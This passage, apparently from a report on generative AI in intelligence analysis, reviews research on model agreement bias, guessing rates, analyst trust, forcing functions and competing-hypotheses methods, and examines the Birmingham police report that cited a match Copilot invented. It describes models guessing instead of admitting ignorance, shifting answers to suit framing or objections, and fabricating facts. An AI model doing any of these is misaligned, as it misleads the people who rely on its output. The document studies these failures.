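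Models also tend to give one another's statements high agreement ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics and then rate their agreement with the statements. When the author was hidden, average agreement exceeded 90% for every pair of models. Most of the statements could not be marked right or wrong, so the result shows similar views but does not prove shared errors. Still, an analyst who asked one of these models to review another's text would usually have received approval.

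The agreement weakened when the models were told who had written a statement. All four agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's model rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Analysts need to consider where a report comes from, but if the source changes how a model interprets the content, the model could distort the evidence before an analyst sees it. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

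Asking a model to review its own work may also be a weak check. Two of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of the others. A model may also lack the skill to see what is wrong with its work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's own jobs, such as planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October scored 65% on average. In November, none of six models reached the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

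### When the model does not know

A question can also imply that an answer exists. If the analyst asks which general leads the plot, a model can name someone or admit that it does not know. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. Its test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know.

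Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with wide knowledge can still have a high guessing rate. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions. The Claude figures are estimated from its overall score, assuming that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This formula fits both Gemini models.

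| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude gave the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. For an analyst, how often a model guesses matters most on obscure subjects. Suppose a model knows the answers to only 10 of 100 questions about the republic's army. If it guesses on half of the rest, it gives 45 wrong answers and 10 right ones. If it guesses on only 4% of the rest, it gives about four wrong answers, and the analyst can see which other questions it couldn't answer.

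These rates describe factual questions on broad public topics. A tool that searches an agency's documents may guess more or less often. Guessing also seems to be a separate weakness from following a frame. GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest agent in Yang's experiment, yet its guessing rate that September was 92% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rates also don't measure how often a model omits evidence. In one coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it omitted key facts more often.

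### More hypotheses, fewer facts

Models do not always keep to a narrow frame when the question allows a broader one. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. The model developed hypotheses freely in one approach and followed set steps in the other. The researchers compared the results with earlier work by online workers with no training in analysis.

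| | Online workers | GPT-4, free | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts found | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| Facts found in full detail | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| Hypotheses found, out of 15 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hypotheses found in full detail | 4 | 6 | 3 |

When GPT-4 worked freely, it found more than twice as many of the expected hypotheses as the workers did, but it cited few facts to support them. The answer key included the fact that a woman had deposited cheques from a named man's account at a particular bank. One of the analyses mentioned only that she had "financial ties" to him. An analyst could accept this without noticing that it omits the account and bank, which identify the records to check.

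The comparison of facts is somewhat unfair because nobody asked for a list of facts in the free approach. Li and colleagues also counted only hypotheses that matched the answer key, so false ones did not lower a model's score. They call the study preliminary, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Still, the results suggest that a model may offer more explanations if the analyst has not already suggested one, though someone must then connect them to the evidence.

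### An analyst who argues back

No one challenged the model's answer in any of these tests. Yang points out that a knowledgeable user could question an agent's choices before it reached a conclusion. A trained analyst might notice that GLM-5.2 had adjusted for the wrong variables, or ask why it had run more analyses for one label than another.

Yang tested part of this by giving GLM-5.2 better instructions at the start. In the vaccine runs where the harm was real, the agent originally gave the right answer 12% of the time. Asking it to estimate the total effect of the exposure raised this to 28%, and also telling it that the visits and medication came after the exposure raised it to 46%. The instructions helped substantially, but whoever wrote them already knew where the mistake was.

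Another problem with challenging a finished answer is that the challenge gives the model a new frame. A model that changes its estimate to suit a stated goal may also abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The analyst objects to every answer, and the model reverses 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. This corrects 12 errors but spoils 40 correct answers, leaving 52 right. An analyst who objected only to wrong answers would do much better, but these experiments do not measure how well analysts can identify them.

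## AI in real analysis: interviews with analysts and two investigated cases

Analysts used AI tools at work before chatbots existed, and researchers have interviewed them about when they started and stopped trusting a tool. These interviews can reveal what made an analyst doubt an output, but not the errors the analyst never noticed. Investigators sometimes find such errors afterwards. Investigations have followed two recent cases, a police report on football supporters in Birmingham, England, and an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

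### What made analysts doubt a tool

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked people in US intelligence to describe an event that had raised or lowered their trust in an AI tool. Twenty-nine people described 30 events. The most prominent factors were how well the tool performed and how well the user could understand what it was doing. Most events involved at least two factors.

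Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* is an early look at nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust in a tool and five about losing it. Trouble understanding the tool came up in all five stories of lost trust, while errors and false alarms came up in only three. Users who understood a tool could keep using it despite its mistakes. One collector of signals intelligence relied on a tool to flag signals that a person might have missed, and allowed for its weakness at identifying them. Some search and rescue planners did not understand the theory behind a mapping tool, so they could not find its errors or allow for them.

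Knowledge of the subject can also expose an error. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier, training off the coast of Virginia, reported a dangerous threat in the air while the supervisor was briefly away. The officer who received the report nearly called the crew to battle stations, then realised from the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence that the threat could not be there. The system was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor did not know this and had only the label to go on. Afterwards the officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back.

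*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) examined how other people affected trust in the same 30 events. Two participants had lost trust in a tool because their colleagues could no longer tell when it was wrong. The colleagues had come to depend on it and had either not learned or not kept up the knowledge they needed to check it. They apparently did not notice the problem themselves.

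One participant's team found that an AI answer was wrong but needed at least a month to work out the right one. By then, other people had "latched on to the AI output" and passed it to their superiors, who then had to hear that it was wrong.

Uncertainty can also be lost before an analyst uses a tool, when the training data is labelled. Another participant described analysts labelling data without being able to rate their confidence or answer "I don't know", so the model was trained on guesses and firm identifications as if they were equally reliable. The layering that the WMD Commission found in the Iraq estimate also lost uncertainty, but in that case an earlier report had recorded it.

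#### Noticing what the tool missed

Analysts rarely have a way to notice evidence that has been left out. Dorton and Stanley (2024) give one of the few examples in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, which added eight interviews with people in national security, aviation and healthcare to the earlier material. In one interview, a user complained that a new version of a system no longer displayed the raw data. Users had watched that data for small signals the AI had missed, and it was their only means of spotting an omission. The designers may have seen it as clutter.

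People may know that something was missed but not why. One of Dorton's participants could not tell whether a tool had failed to detect something or had flagged it and a person had disregarded the alert. These faults need different remedies, and only a record of past alerts would show which one occurred.

Very few of these people describe abandoning a tool. More often, they used it for fewer things or looked for confirmation elsewhere. A second opinion can also mislead. In one case, outside analysts said an AI output must be inaccurate, but it was right.

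The interviews have two main weaknesses as evidence. The researchers asked about trust, but someone can distrust a tool without checking it. Most of the events also involved older tools. *From reliability to fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle verify a classifier's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it is wrong. The article treats language models in intelligence analysis as a different challenge. An analyst can't check a paragraph about a general's motives by looking at a physical object.

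### Checks that depend on colleagues

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced British defence analysts about a memorable task. The paper discusses AI only in its suggestions for designing tools, so the interviews show which of the analysts' habits might catch an AI error but not whether they do.

One habit is making analysts justify their judgments to colleagues. One analyst described appointing a devil's advocate and reviewing the analysis if its author could not defend a point. Another kept a record of sources in case somebody asked about a judgment years later. Both practices should expose an unsupported AI statement, as long as the colleague does not accept the tool's answer as a justification.

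Another safeguard is knowing where information is kept. One analyst remarked that people realise there is more to find only if they know which databases to search. A tool that searches every database at once saves effort, but a newcomer who has only used such a tool may never learn what each database should contain, which would make missing material harder to notice. Another analyst described stopping after researching everything that came to mind, which is a weak stopping rule for someone who does not know what the tool has left out.

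### What senior officials want to know

The people who read intelligence may be more suspicious of AI than those who produce it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) spoke to 30 analysts and officials for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented AI outputs while dealing with a threat to an election.

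The officials scrutinised the AI material much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They were all uneasy about models whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would let an AI finding start an inquiry, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

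If officials behaved this way at work, they would resist frame errors more than evidence errors. But they knew researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. They also knew which items came from AI, which real readers may not know. Participants in the interviews mostly thought it was enough to state in a finished report that AI had been used, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the tool's limits.

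Hughes and colleagues say that technical detail should shrink as a report moves up. The analyst starts with several measures of a model's errors and the origin of its data, reduces them to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combines these into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating helps determine which probability words the report uses.

A busy minister could not use the full set of measures, but a single figure can hide the kind of error that matters most. Suppose two tools each sort 1,000 messages, of which 100 are relevant. The first flags 90 of the relevant messages and 10 irrelevant ones. The second flags 80 relevant messages and nothing else. Both make 20 errors, so both are 98% accurate, but the second misses 20 relevant messages while the first misses only 10.

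Hughes and colleagues note that corroborating AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tools save. One of their interviewees worried that a tool can return an expected and convenient answer so quickly that the analyst pays less attention to alternative sources.

### Whether AI shapes the question

All these interviews deal with outputs that somebody can examine. A broader argument is that generative AI has its main influence earlier, when the analyst frames the problem. Older technology gave analysts more data or faster processing, but a language model can also propose hypotheses, group the options and write the explanation each time the analyst returns to the problem. On this view, the analyst's job shifts from interpreting events to judging the model's interpretation of them.

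This position rests on the theory that thinking is spread across people, tools and surroundings, and no measurements of working analysts support it. The co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues makes it more plausible, but the researchers had set the topic. To test the argument directly, researchers could have analysts write down their questions and hypotheses before consulting a model, then check which ones they keep. In the best-documented case of an AI error in a real assessment, people had settled on the frame first.

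### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group recommended that Maccabi's supporters get no tickets, as West Midlands Police had argued. The government then asked the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, to examine the police's evidence. Cooke (2026) gave his preliminary views on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, after his team had received about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews.

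The police first planned for away supporters to attend. They changed their minds after speaking to Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and after reading official Dutch reports. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the police's assessment of events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point".

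The order of events matters for judging what AI contributed.

| Date in 2025 | What the police did | Accuracy, according to Cooke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Held a video meeting with Dutch police | Nobody recorded it, and the officer who took notes disposed of them after writing an email |
| 7 October | Briefed the advisory group orally | Sound, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags |
| 10 October | Sent the group's chair a letter | Some inaccurate statements and a lack of balance |
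| 16 October | Briefed the group again; the group advised against away tickets | Did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | Gave the group a written report | Repeated inaccuracies from the letter and added more |

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. One was a claim that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, a match that never took place. An interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

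The other seven concerned Amsterdam.

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 police officers deployed | Dutch police said 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Over 200 fans linked to the Israeli military | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
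| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver; others attacked vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several officers injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven made the disorder or the Maccabi supporters look worse than the evidence justified. Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police. The pattern fits the data/frame model's prediction that surviving errors tend to agree with the frame, although Cooke presented the eight as examples, not a full count. The police also had contrary evidence, since the Dutch reports they had used in their planning described the canal incident and the injured officer correctly.

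The false match was a different sort of error. The sentence Cooke quotes alleged no violence. It gave a plausible opponent, competition and date, so a reader who already expected trouble from the supporters had nothing to object to. Anyone could have checked it against a list of either club's matches, but nobody who prepared or approved the report caught the error.

#### Why nobody stopped it

The police wrote the report in about a week, after the group's chair asked for it amid strong public criticism of the advice of 16 October. It contained much more material than the earlier briefings. The writers were therefore adding evidence to a conclusion that their force had already defended in public, which made the conclusion harder to question.

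Some of the report's material also bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. Senior approval did not make up for this, because the approvers saw a finished statement with no sign of where it had come from.

Even the chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave the wrong origin for the match. On 6 January he told MPs "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled", according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026). He later wrote to the committee that he had recently learned the match came from Copilot and had not meant to mislead Parliament. If the officer did find nothing in the specialist systems, that should have cast doubt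 on a match supplied by a general tool.

The officials in the British exercise gave AI material extra scrutiny because they knew it came from AI. In Birmingham, the information about where the item came from had been lost by the time it reached the people who might have been suspicious.

The evidence that the police never sought, which no AI tool had filtered out, probably mattered more. They asked only Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters and apparently contacted no force in other countries where the team had played more recently. They also failed to consult representatives of the local Jewish community before recommending the ban. The committee thought the police had missed a chance to hear a different view of the supporters.

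#### Whether AI caused the ban

Some press accounts overstate the role of the AI error. Computing's headline puts it "behind" the decision to ban the supporters, and JNS's *UK lawmakers confirm cops used AI false data to ban Israelis* (2026) describes the police as relying on false AI-generated information to justify the ban. But the police had already persuaded the group by the time the false match appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group gave its advice. Cooke found that the briefing on 16 October contained none of the inaccuracies that first appeared in that report.

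The report may still have helped to keep the ban in place. The group's chair had said it would be the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, may have meant this when it wrote that the document "underpinned the decision" (IOPC, 2026), a description that does not fit the dates if taken literally.

AI supplied other information besides the match. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them. The committee does not say which claims these were or when someone ran the query. If that was before 16 October, Copilot's answer could have influenced the recommendation, even though that day's briefing did not repeat the inaccuracies. Cooke thought the inaccuracies "would of course have been" in the commanders'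 minds, but this was his inference about what they knew, not something he found in the recordings.

It is also unclear whether anyone doubted the Copilot material. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. That could mean the staff member never checked the information, or learned that it was wrong and let it stand. In the second case, someone questioned the error but the doubt went no further, as happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The investigators had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

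#### How common such errors are

The Birmingham case shows one way an AI error can pass from a search into a report, through senior approval and on to decision-makers. Like the inquiries into earlier intelligence failures, it cannot show how often this happens. The public learned of the case because the decision was controversial, someone leaked the report, journalists rang the Dutch police, and MPs and inspectors could demand documents.

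Suppose 1,000 false AI items enter one country's intelligence reports in a year, and one in 250 becomes public. In another country, eight enter and half become public. Both countries have four known cases, although the first has 125 times as many errors.

To estimate the rate, reviewers would have to take a random sample of finished reports, including those that caused no trouble, and trace each statement to its source. That would reveal false items, but to find left-out evidence they would also have to repeat the searches and see what the tool had failed to show.

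### The school in Minab

Investigators have published the main steps in the Birmingham case, but the public does not yet know the steps in the strike on the school in Minab.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system that Palantir equips with AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

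Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each would put the failure in a different place. Outdated intelligence is an evidence error, and it may have been in a database long before any AI tool used it, like the old embassy address in Belgrade. Ignored warnings would mean someone questioned the target. Over-reliance would mean people accepted the system's output without enough checking. All three could be true of the same strike, but officials' accounts to reporters do not establish any of them.

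Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is right, the software could have contributed without malfunctioning, because a system that displays an old record exactly as it was entered can make the record look current.

Maven reportedly ran the language model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. His answer leaves open whether Claude processed any information about the school.

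A human who makes the decision may still have little chance to question the information behind it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone had for each decision, because many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets weeks ahead. To find out whether the person who approved this strike had a real chance to catch the error, investigators would need to know how old the information about the building was, whether the screen showed the date of that information, who had raised a warning, and whether the warning reached the approver before the strike.

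## Tests of ways to make analysts question AI input

An agency can help the people who approve targets or sign reports catch errors by changing the tool, the procedure or the training. In earlier experiments, having people answer before they see the AI's answer and marking doubtful figures in colour both showed promise. Trials with working intelligence analysts are rarer, and the main ones test a technique that predates today's AI tools.

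### Planning before asking the tool

Many analysts start work without a clear plan. In earlier research summarised in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (2021), Dhami and Careless asked 144 British analysts to put six activities in order, from identifying the client's needs to reporting the conclusions. Only 16% chose the logical order. Analysts tended to skip or delay planning, or to interpret data before processing them, and neither training nor experience made a difference.

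The Analysis Support Guide is meant to correct this. At the planning stage, before analysts choose where to search, it prompts them to write down a hypothesis and the information that could disprove it. This should help them notice when an AI search leaves out evidence, because they have already listed what ought to exist. But the guide has had only a small test, in which fourteen analysts commented on a draft. Their comments show whether the advice made sense to them, but not whether people who follow it make fewer mistakes.

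Training in how AI works has similarly little evidence behind it. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues for such training but does not test it. Ellison wants analysts to ask what questions a tool can address, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. Ellison also warns that people examine output less closely when it matches their expectations, as the data/frame model predicts.

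### Making people think before they accept an answer

An explanation may help people judge an AI recommendation, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to think about a question before they accept the AI's answer.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

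One forcing design showed the suggestion only when the participant clicked a button. Another had participants answer before seeing the suggestion, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
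| Same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forced reflection helped when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions it made almost no difference. The likely reason is that it also led people to reject some good suggestions. The table implies that, when the AI was right, about 72% of people with explanations picked the right ingredient, compared with 67% of those who had to reflect. Forced reflection therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If *w* is the share of questions on which the AI is wrong, the two effects cancel out when

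19*w* = 5(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 5/24, so on these figures forced reflection raises overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The estimate is rough, because the five-point loss could be due to chance. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. An agency that feared accepting a false warning more than rejecting a true one could justify forced reflection even if the tool were wrong less often.

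On average, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their wish to use the system did not drop significantly. The drop was significant among people who enjoy demanding thought, who also trusted the forcing designs less. They also improved most at making complete decisions, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. However, both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove.

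Later experiments have tried gentler methods, such as showing people only part of the explanation for an AI suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) moved the prompt earlier, to the plan of steps that many AI tools now produce before writing a draft. For an analyst, such a plan belongs partly to the first work stage because it shows how the tool has interpreted the question.

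In one test, 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if an important step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no prompt. The first group accepted faulty drafts least often and the second accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt.

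The accuracy results are harder to interpret. In the raw figures, participants who looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately. Ghosh and colleagues report that this group was the least accurate after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, yet they describe the two results as consistent. The experiment therefore weakly supports asking about assumptions. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't choose prompts by how helpful users find them, since participants rated the combination of both prompts most helpful although it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

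In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins objects that many such experiments have too few participants and that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read share their data openly. The evidence for forced reflection comes from a few tasks, none of them intelligence analysis, and people who were made to reflect still accepted many wrong answers in those tasks.

### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

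Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation. The US government and the British Ministry of Defence both include it in their guides to analytic techniques. An analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes items that don't help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

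The following matrix applies ACH to the small republic example, using invented ratings. The last item of evidence is the AI's mistranslation about a general who was in fact too ill to attend the parade.

| Evidence | Army supports a fair election | Junior officers stage a coup | President cancels the election with the army's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior general swears loyalty in public | 1 | 1 | 1 |
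| The garrison near the capital cancels leave | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Officials have not ordered ballot papers | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| The general "refused" to attend the president's parade | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −4 | −1 | −2 |

The coup ranks as the most likely explanation. If a linguist corrects the translation, the last row no longer counts, the totals become −3, −1 and 0, and the president's own plot ranks first. One false item from an AI tool has changed the answer, even though the analyst filled in the matrix correctly.

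The matrix is just as vulnerable to what an AI tool leaves out. If the tool never finds the report about ballot papers, correcting the translation produces only a tie between the coup and the president's plot. If it never suggests that the president might cancel the election, the third column is missing and the coup ranks first whether or not the translation is right. Analysts using ACH are supposed to think of all the hypotheses and collect all the important evidence, but they cannot tell from the arithmetic whether they have missed any.

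Counting only negative ratings is another weakness. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four items strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. A rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1 and wins. Ignoring supporting evidence might be reasonable if one contrary fact could disprove a hypothesis, as a black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but few intelligence hypotheses can be disproved that way.

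### Whether ACH helps analysts

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. This is apparently the experiment that Paul Lehner, a member of the team, published with colleagues in 2008. The participants considered three explanations for a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship *Iowa*: a crew member had rammed the powder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

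Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The researchers chose the items so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, while the evidence as a whole favoured friction. Half the participants rated each item in an ACH matrix as they read it. The others filled in a matrix only at the end.

Most participants recognised whether an item supported or contradicted a hypothesis, but they gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. Cheikes and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between participants' confidence in a hypothesis and their ratings of the next round of evidence for it. Among people without analyst experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. After all 60 items, both halves of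 the sample still had the most confidence, on average, in the ramming explanation.

ACH reduced bias among beginners but not among experienced analysts, and it did not persuade either group of the better-supported explanation. The subgroups had only five to seven people each. Nobody has established the cause of the explosion, so the researchers used their own ratings to decide which explanation the evidence favoured.

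A larger trial used a problem with a calculable answer. Fifty British analysts, with 14 months' experience on average, had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. Half had just had half a day of ACH training and had to use the technique. Two papers report this trial. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave afterwards, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work.

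| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

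ACH made analysts much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but it did not make their answers more accurate. The difference in average error could be due to chance. Analysts who used ACH were also less consistent, and nine of them reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix.

The correct answer depended on the tribes' population shares. The most likely tribe, the Conda, made up 30% of the population, and the Acanda only 5%. Combining all the evidence correctly gives the Conda a 46% chance and the Acanda 8%. Without the population shares, the same calculation gives the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, so even an analyst who weighed the 12 characteristics perfectly would choose the least likely tribe. ACH has no step for including population shares.

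Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the task was somewhat unfavourable to ACH for this reason. The task also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of a missing one. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the trial tested ACH as analysts actually use it.

The effect on bias was mixed. ACH users were more likely to consider how well each item distinguished between the tribes, but they were no more likely to suggest future evidence against their conclusion than evidence for it. There was also little bias to remove, since only four of the untrained analysts relied on supporting evidence alone.

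The reliability of AI output is often uncertain. The tribe problem left out this uncertainty by telling analysts that the man had been given a truth serum. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports an experiment on judging hypotheses from such uncertain evidence. The experiment also did not support the claim that ACH improves probability judgments.

Simple statistical adjustments reduced error more than ACH did in the tribe trial. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging the figures across all 50 analysts brought the overall reduction to 61%. Groups of just three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging. But averaging improved randomly generated answers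 by a similar amount, so most of the gain came from evening out extreme figures. Averaging would not remove an error that all the analysts had taken from the same AI summary.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Tim Miller, who co-wrote Zheng's mathematical version of the data/frame model, proposes that AI tools give people evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of a verdict. The analyst would choose which hypotheses to examine and decide between them. Like ACH, this would show contrary evidence beside supporting evidence, but the analyst would not have to ignore the supporting evidence.

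Likelihood ratios show how such a display could work. In the earlier example, the ratio in favour of the army supporting the president was 4 for the general's order to stay loyal and 1/8 for the notice about cancelled leave. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these ratios into weights that can be added:

log₂ 4 + log₂ (1/8) = 2 − 3 = −1

A result of −1 means odds of 1 to 2, the same answer as before. A tool that gave only a verdict would report that the army will probably desert the president. Displaying the two weights as well would show the analyst that this conclusion depends on a two-line notice in a provincial newspaper, which the analyst could then look up.

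The display would still contain any errors in the evidence. If the tool counted the general's order three times because it appeared in three summaries, the analyst would see a weight of 6 in favour of loyalty instead of 2. The tool's choice of weights is also an interpretation, and an analyst may find it hard to dispute a precise number.

Zheng's untested skin cancer prototype follows this approach. In the tribe trial, analysts who were better at recognising useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities when working without ACH, but there was almost no such relationship with ACH. Showing analysts which evidence matters may therefore not be enough if they have no sound way to combine it.

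### Source records, labels and official standards

Keeping a link to the original is the main remedy for errors that enter when a tool extracts facts or drafts text. A useful provenance record for the mistranslated interview would include the radio station, the date and the passage in its original language, so that anyone who doubted the translation could check it. It would also show that an AI tool had translated the passage and that no linguist had checked the result.

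US analysts already have to meet standards that point in this direction. Congress called for them in 2004, after the failed estimate on Iraq's weapons, and they are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, sets out what the directive requires. Analysis must be objective, free of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

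1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments.
3. Distinguish information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis is relevant to the client and what it implies.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether and why judgments have changed.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

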